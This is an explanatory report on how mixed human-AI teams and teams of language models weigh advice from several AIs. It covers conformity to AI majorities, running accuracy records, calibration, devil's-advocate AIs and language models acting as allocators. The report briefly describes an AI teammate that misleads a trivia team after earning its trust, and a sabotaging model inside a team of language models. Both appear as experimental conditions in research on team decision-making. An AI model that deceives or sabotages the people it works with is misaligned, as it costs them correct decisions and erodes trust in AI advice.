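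Suppose the four AIs were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. By the two-standard-error rule, a group would need about 15 answers from each AI to tell the best from the worst. That is 60 consultations, but the trivia game with chips had only 45 questions. Few groups could have worked out the full ranking, however willing they were to explore.

A group that stays with an AI until it makes a mistake, then moves on to the next, will spend more time with the better AIs because they go longer between mistakes. Over many consultations, this simple rule gives the right answer 81% of the time, compared with 75% for picking an AI at random. But it only works if the group is willing to try another AI.

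Caution about losing points seems to have been part of the problem. Ye and colleagues found that models predicting a group's choices from its estimates of accuracy did better when they included prospect theory, an account of choice in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. A group loses points as soon as it consults an AI, but what it learns about that AI helps only on later questions, so someone who dislikes losses will explore too little.

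### Do several AIs put pressure on people?

People advised by several AIs may follow the majority because it is larger, whatever its track record. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 online workers in Japan. Each worked alone and made 50 yes-or-no predictions about people's incomes, reoffending or speed dates, first unaided and then after reading advice from one, three or five AIs.

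The AIs were simple statistical models, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words. Each AI answered exactly 35 of the 50 questions correctly. Because they were equally accurate, nobody could learn which one was better, so the experiment isolates the effect of numbers.

Having three AIs rather than one improved accuracy on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Accuracy on the reoffending task did not differ significantly. Having five AIs brought no further benefit on any task.

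The table shows how often people switched when the majority of the AIs disagreed with their first answer. The lead is the number of AIs in the majority minus the number in the minority.

| Split among the AIs | Lead | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 1 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2 to 1 | 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3 to 0 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
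| 4 to 1 | 3 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5 to 0 | 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

Much of this is reasonable. If the AIs err independently, the log-odds formula implies that only the lead should matter. Before advice, people were right 64% of the time on average. Someone with that accuracy should put the chance that the AIs are right at 57% when their lead is one and 88% when it is three. People should therefore nearly always switch when three AIs agree against them, but they switched less often.

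Even when the lead was the same, people were less likely to switch if any of the AIs dissented. On every task, they switched less often for four AIs against one than for three against none, and less often for three against two than for a single AI. A visible dissenter seems to have counted for more than one vote. The rows come from different people and different questions, and some of the gaps are small, but they are all in the same direction.

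Tsuchiya and Baba see the dissenter's effect as a useful check on conformity. When three AIs were all wrong about an income, people who had been right kept their answer only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when the AIs were split. But a dissenter also makes people less willing to follow a majority that is right. In the reoffending task with five AIs, people who initially disagreed with the majority ended up right 67% of the time when the AIs were unanimous and 37% when one dissented.

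Social pressure probably explains little of the switching. Psychologists distinguish between following a group because it seems likely to be right and following it to fit in. People rated the pressure they felt from the AIs at 1.1 to 1.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6, and the ratings didn't increase with the number of AIs. Those who reported more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational style didn't significantly change accuracy or how often people switched. Some participants wrote that repeated opinions felt pushy, so a minority may have reacted to the AIs as they would to a group of people.

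Quiz teams could consult each other and often knew something about the question, so they were better protected from a wrong majority than these participants.

### Why were the AIs easier to tell apart than people?

The quiz AIs differed widely in accuracy. Under the two-standard-error rule, a team needs only six questions to tell an AI that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 30% of the time, compared with 87 to tell apart two people who are right 60% and 45% of the time. The 1,440 decisions average about 30 per team in each match, so a team could spot a very bad AI well before the match ended, but it would have needed many more questions to tell apart two middling AIs.

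The players' knowledge also helped. An expert can often recognise a wrong answer as soon as it appears, and can tell a near miss from nonsense, which someone who knows nothing about the subject can't do. Musaffar's students got only about a third of their hard questions right, so they usually had to wait for the correct answer to learn anything about a teammate.

Drafting two AIs out of eight also forced teams to compare them, just as being limited to following three people forced Almaatouq's participants to compare. Teams could learn about AIs they hadn't picked as well, because they heard their opponents' AIs buzz in.

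And nobody had to be polite to an AI.

The tournament had all of these features at once, so we can't tell from it which mattered most. Researchers could separate them by having teams draft unseen human players under nicknames, with the same range of accuracy as the AIs. If teams ranked the people as accurately as they ranked the AIs, the format and the wide gaps in accuracy would be enough to explain the result. Less accurate rankings would mean that something about judging people makes the task harder.

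Better AIs may also be harder to tell apart. By the same rule, a team would need about 280 questions to distinguish an AI that is right 96% of the time from one that is right 92% of the time, although a team that chose the less accurate one would get only about four more questions wrong in every hundred.

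## What helps a team weight its members better?

Researchers have proposed many ways to help teams weight their members better, but have tried few of them in groups that include an AI. Much of the evidence comes from people working alone, groups without an AI, or teams made up only of language models.

### Answering before the AI speaks

The simplest remedy is for everyone to record an answer before seeing the AI's. This stops people from copying the AI and shows the team what each person knew on their own.

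Having members answer independently mainly protects the team against a bad AI. While the AI is good, copying it works almost as well as combining independent answers, but if the AI gets worse, the members who copy it get worse too.

It is unknown how much real groups benefit from answering before they see the AI's answer. Every team in Musaffar's trivia experiment and Gor's quiz experiment answered first, so neither experiment has a comparison group.

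*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, compared teams that talked before seeing an AI's answer with teams that talked only afterwards. Teams of four students solved 19 logic puzzles. Everyone first had a minute to answer alone. Some teams then talked for a minute, agreed on an answer, saw the AI's answer and had another minute to revise theirs. The others saw the AI's answer straight away and had two minutes to discuss it. The AI's answers were scripted, and 13 of the 19 were right.

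| Share of puzzles right | Talked first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of private answers, weighted by confidence | 50.0% | 57.9% |
| After talking, before seeing the AI | 57.9% | – |
| Final answer | 75.0% | 78.9% |

Teams that saw the AI first finished four points ahead of the others, but they had started eight points ahead. The paper reports six teams, though its figures fit seven, three of which saw the AI first. Even if every answer were independent, the standard error of the final gap would be about seven points, so the experiment can't show which order is better.

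Teams that talked first gave up fewer correct answers for the AI's wrong ones, but they also kept more wrong answers when the AI was right. They had only half as long to consider the AI's answer, which may explain why they relied on it less. Answering alone also has a drawback, since it took a third of the time for each puzzle.

### Showing everyone's record

A running record of each member's accuracy means people don't have to remember who was right. The best evidence that it helps comes from Almaatouq's study, where groups without an AI made smaller errors when members could see everyone's performance. But in Mahmoodi's study, pairs kept giving each other nearly equal weight even when they could see both scores. A record may therefore help only if people are willing to act on it.

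None of the experiments described here gave a mixed team a running record of how both its people and its AI had performed. Gor and colleagues recommend showing an AI's successes and failures by topic as the work goes on. *Beyond Predictions* describes a version for individuals, who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases as well as its overall accuracy of 80%. Dividing a record by topic leaves less evidence for each topic, though. If a team has answered 45 questions split evenly among five topics, each topic's accuracy figure is based on nine questions and has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

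A scoreboard's designers must also decide how far back it goes. In Musaffar's experiment, a scoreboard covering all 25 rounds could have encouraged teams to keep trusting the AI, because the AI's good early rounds would have partly hidden its later decline.

Showing only the last five answers would reveal the change sooner, but with more false alarms. The chance of getting two or fewer of those five right is about 76% for an AI with 35% accuracy and about 10% for one with 75% accuracy, so a team that reacted to every bad run would sometimes drop a good AI.

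*Σ-Mem* (2026), a memory system for teams of language models, tracks whether members who agree are supporting each other independently or making the same mistakes, as well as how accurate each member is on different kinds of task. A human team could do something similar by counting how often two members give the same wrong answer. If both are right half the time on four-option questions and err independently, this should happen on about 8% of questions. If the figure is much higher, their agreement probably deserves less weight.

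### Making confidence comparable

Confidence scores are hard to compare when one member's 90% means the same as another's 70%. The usual remedy is calibration, which adjusts the scores so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites two studies of people using one AI, by Vodrahalli and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues, in which better-calibrated confidence scores did not improve people's decisions. In the first, people tended to do better when the AI's scores were too high or too low.

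Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez offer the explanation that people know things the AI doesn't. Suppose an AI is 80% confident on each of 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. On 20 of them, the person using it is sure of the opposite answer, and the AI gets only 8 of those right, compared with 72 of the other 80. The AI's confidence is accurate overall, but someone who takes it at face value on those 20 questions gives up an answer that is right 60% of the time. To be useful, the AI's confidence has to be accurate at each level of the person's own confidence.

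Calibration doesn't solve the problem of combining several members' answers either. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* describes a "no-free-lunch" result in which any fixed, nontrivial rule for combining calibrated confidences can sometimes do worse than the least accurate member. An invented example with two AIs shows how this can happen.

| | First 100 questions | Second 100 questions | Total right |
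|---|---|---|---|
| AI A | 90% confident, 90 right | 70% confident, 70 right | 160 |
| AI B | 80% confident, 100 right | 80% confident, 60 right | 160 |
| Follow the more confident AI | Follows A, 90 right | Follows B, 60 right | 150 |

Both AIs, A and B, are perfectly calibrated, but a team that follows whichever is more confident gets fewer right answers than if it always followed the same one, whether A or B. The team could notice this by recording B's accuracy separately for questions on which A is very confident.

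Checking whether confidence scores match accuracy takes a lot of data. By the two-standard-error rule, a team needs 36 answers given with 90% confidence to tell whether such answers are right 90% of the time or only 80%. Confidence scores that can be compared between members would help most in a team that uses the same AI for a long time.

### Explanations that cite evidence

An explanation can help people weigh an answer when they don't know the track record of the person or AI that gave it. In the quiz tournament, explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with 12% more switches from wrong answers to right ones. The link may not be causal, because a better AI might both cite clues and be right more often, or good explanations might be easier to write for easy questions. Gor and colleagues call for experiments that vary the explanations while keeping the answers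 the same.

Citing evidence helps only if people can check whether it supports the answer. Quiz players could compare a cited clue with the question in front of them. A team that lacks the relevant knowledge may give the most weight to whichever member writes most convincingly.

Language models can have the same problem. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models answers from four peers. Three of the answers were wrong but had plausible reasoning. On 40 graduate-level science questions, GPT-5-mini was right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.5% when it saw the peers' answers, and 75% when it also saw their reasoning. The drop from 87.5% to 75% amounts to five questions. Across the six models they tested without further training, seeing the reasoning lowered three scores, raised one and left two unchanged.

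### An AI that argues against the group

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues tried using a language model as a devil's advocate in groups. According to *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), the model argued against either an AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion. A devil's advocate is meant to get people to re-examine an answer they had all accepted, and to make it easier for anyone with private doubts to speak.

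*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) provides some evidence for the second effect. A junior member of one group felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But participants described the effect on decisions as subtle, and another junior member doubted that it was worth the effort. The paper proposes that too much challenge could overload a group and make its discussions unpleasant. This would fit Yan's finding that contrarian AIs made group members less comfortable speaking up.

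If an AI always opposes the majority, its disagreement is no evidence of whether the majority is right, and only its arguments can help the team decide. People who treat the disagreement as a real second opinion may abandon good answers.

Tsuchiya and Baba measured how genuine disagreement affects individuals with three AI advisers. The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the answer most of the AIs gave.

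| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AIs' correct answer when all three agreed | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Adopted it when one AI dissented | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Kept their own correct answer when all three AIs agreed | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept it when one AI dissented | 60% | 75% | 65% |

If an artificial dissenter had the same effect, on the income task it would save 39 correct answers for every 100 cases in which the majority was wrong and lose 44 for every 100 in which it was right. It would therefore help only if the majority was wrong in more than 53% of these disagreements. The thresholds for the reoffending and dating tasks are 41% and 40%.

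A devil's advocate would probably have less effect than a real dissenter, who also reduces the majority's lead from three votes to one. But if the gains and losses shrank in proportion, the thresholds would stay the same. A devil's advocate should therefore speak mainly when there is some reason to doubt the majority, such as a record of its members making the same mistakes.

### Letting a formula combine the answers

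A team could also skip the discussion and use a formula to decide. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which people who picked among several opinions rarely beat a simple average. A formula also isn't affected by the wish to avoid offending friends, and it can use the log-odds weights if the team has a good record of everyone's accuracy.

Discussion can produce answers that nobody had proposed. In the quiz tournament, either the players' joint first answer or an answer from one of their two AIs was right on 81.2% of questions, while the teams' final answers were right on 81.7%. A formula that always picked the best of those earlier answers would therefore have done slightly worse than the teams. Experts discussing a clue can notice that every answer so far is wrong and use parts of those answers to find a better one.

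Natali's students also did better by talking than a confidence-weighted vote of their private answers would have done. In the teams that talked first, discussion led to 32 errors before the AI gave its answer, while the vote would have led to 38. That difference is small and comes from four teams, and the vote weighted people by their own confidence instead of their track records.

Teams of language models show the same pattern. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models answer 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Discussion beat a simple majority vote on all five, by 2 to 14 percentage points.

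None of these comparisons uses weights based on a long record of members' accuracy, although a formula should do best with such a record. A fair test would record everyone's private answers, calculate the choice that log-odds weighting gives, and compare it with the team's decision after discussion.

### Would a language model weight the members better?

A language model could read the record and the chat, then decide how much influence each member gets. When Musaffar and colleagues tried this on their trivia games, the models scored about as well as the students. Like the students, the models scored lower once the AI member began to mislead the team. Scores fell the most for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two models trained to reason step by step.

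Musaffar and colleagues suggest that a small error early in the reasoning may grow at later steps. They also point out that these models' scores had the most room to fall, because they were the highest while the AI was reliable.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The replay didn't compare them with a simple formula applied to the same record, so it can't show whether they used the record well.

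Newer models can pick out a reliable source when sources differ greatly in reliability. Zhou and colleagues gave models five past questions with four peers' answers, and the most capable models identified the reliable peer more than 85% of the time. This was much easier than judging three students, because in the hardest version one peer was always right and the other three were always wrong. No allocator can reliably tell a player who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 45% of the time using only 25 right-or-wrong results.

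Zhou and colleagues also found that models tended to neglect the record when it appeared alongside the current question. To counter this, they had the model read the record and summarise how reliable each peer was before it saw the new question and answers. They tested this on two small models, each with one peer that was always right and one that was always wrong. On coding questions, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 75.7% for Qwen 2.5-3B and from 37.8% to 63.5% for Llama 3.2-3B. Always following the reliable peer would have given 100%, so both models still made poor use of the record.

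With larger models, the researchers compared this method with showing the peers' answers without any record. When three of the four peers were always wrong, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions rose from 91.1% to between 96.7% and 97.8%, depending on the version of the method. GPT-5.2's rose from 85.6% to 88.9%. When all the peers were trying to answer correctly, the gains were smaller and less consistent. This comparison measures how much having a record helps, but not whether reading it first makes a difference.

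Relying on a source's past record can also do harm when its reliability changes. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40% when the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the unreliable peer gave the right one. Musaffar's students faced the same problem, since the AI had earned their trust before it misled them.

Teams of models can also give an expert too little weight even when told which member is the expert. Pappu and colleagues gave one model in each team an expert's knowledge of how to rank 15 items for surviving on the Moon. The team's ranking errors were 79% higher than the expert's alone when the other members were not told who the expert was, and 82% higher when they were. Teams that deferred to the expert did better than teams that looked for a middle position. The experiment used older, cheaper models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

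The benchmark results are more encouraging, and the teams included newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Share of questions right | Team not told who is best | Team told | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
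| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is using expertise, not finding it. The Moon task supports this, but on three of the five benchmarks, telling the team who was best closed more than half of the gap to the table's last column. Teams that were told also beat the best single model on four of the five. The largest loss was 24% for teams that were told who the expert was and 41.1% for teams that weren't, though the paper's summary wrongly gives the 41.1% figure for teams that knew.

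The researchers named the best model for each question, which is far more than a real team would know. Finding the expert may therefore be a bigger obstacle in practice than the paper suggests.

One benefit of the models' tendency to compromise is that the group's performance barely suffered when one member tried to sabotage it. An allocator that gave one member nearly all the influence would do better when that member was an expert and much worse when it was a saboteur.

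### When the truth arrives late or never

Many of these remedies depend on outcome feedback. A hiring committee may wait a year to learn whether it chose well, and it may never find out how good the rejected candidates were.

| Remedy | Main evidence so far | Does it need outcome feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers first | Calculations; no comparison in groups | No |
| Talking before seeing the AI | About seven small teams | No |
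| Running records | Groups without an AI; language models | Yes |
| Calibrated confidence | Individuals | Yes |
| Explanations that cite evidence | Quiz teams, without a controlled comparison | No, if members can check the evidence |
| A devil's advocate | Groups | No |
| A vote weighted by stated confidence | Private answers from four teams | No |
| A vote weighted by log-odds | Calculations and simulations | Yes |
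| A language model as allocator | Replayed games; teams of models | Usually |

A team can test its members on old cases whose outcomes it already knows. A few dozen cases would be enough to reveal a large gap in accuracy, but distinguishing two people of similar skill would take many more. The old cases must resemble the new ones, and the AI's training data must not include their outcomes.

A capable model might be able to build a record of its peers' accuracy without feedback. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the record contains past questions and the peers' answers, but not the correct answers. A model that can work out the correct answers can grade its peers itself. This works best on questions the model could have answered alone, so it is least useful on the questions where the team most needs help.

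Late feedback is still useful for judging people, whose abilities usually change slowly, but it is less useful for judging an AI. By the time the results of a year's decisions arrive, the team may have switched to a newer model.
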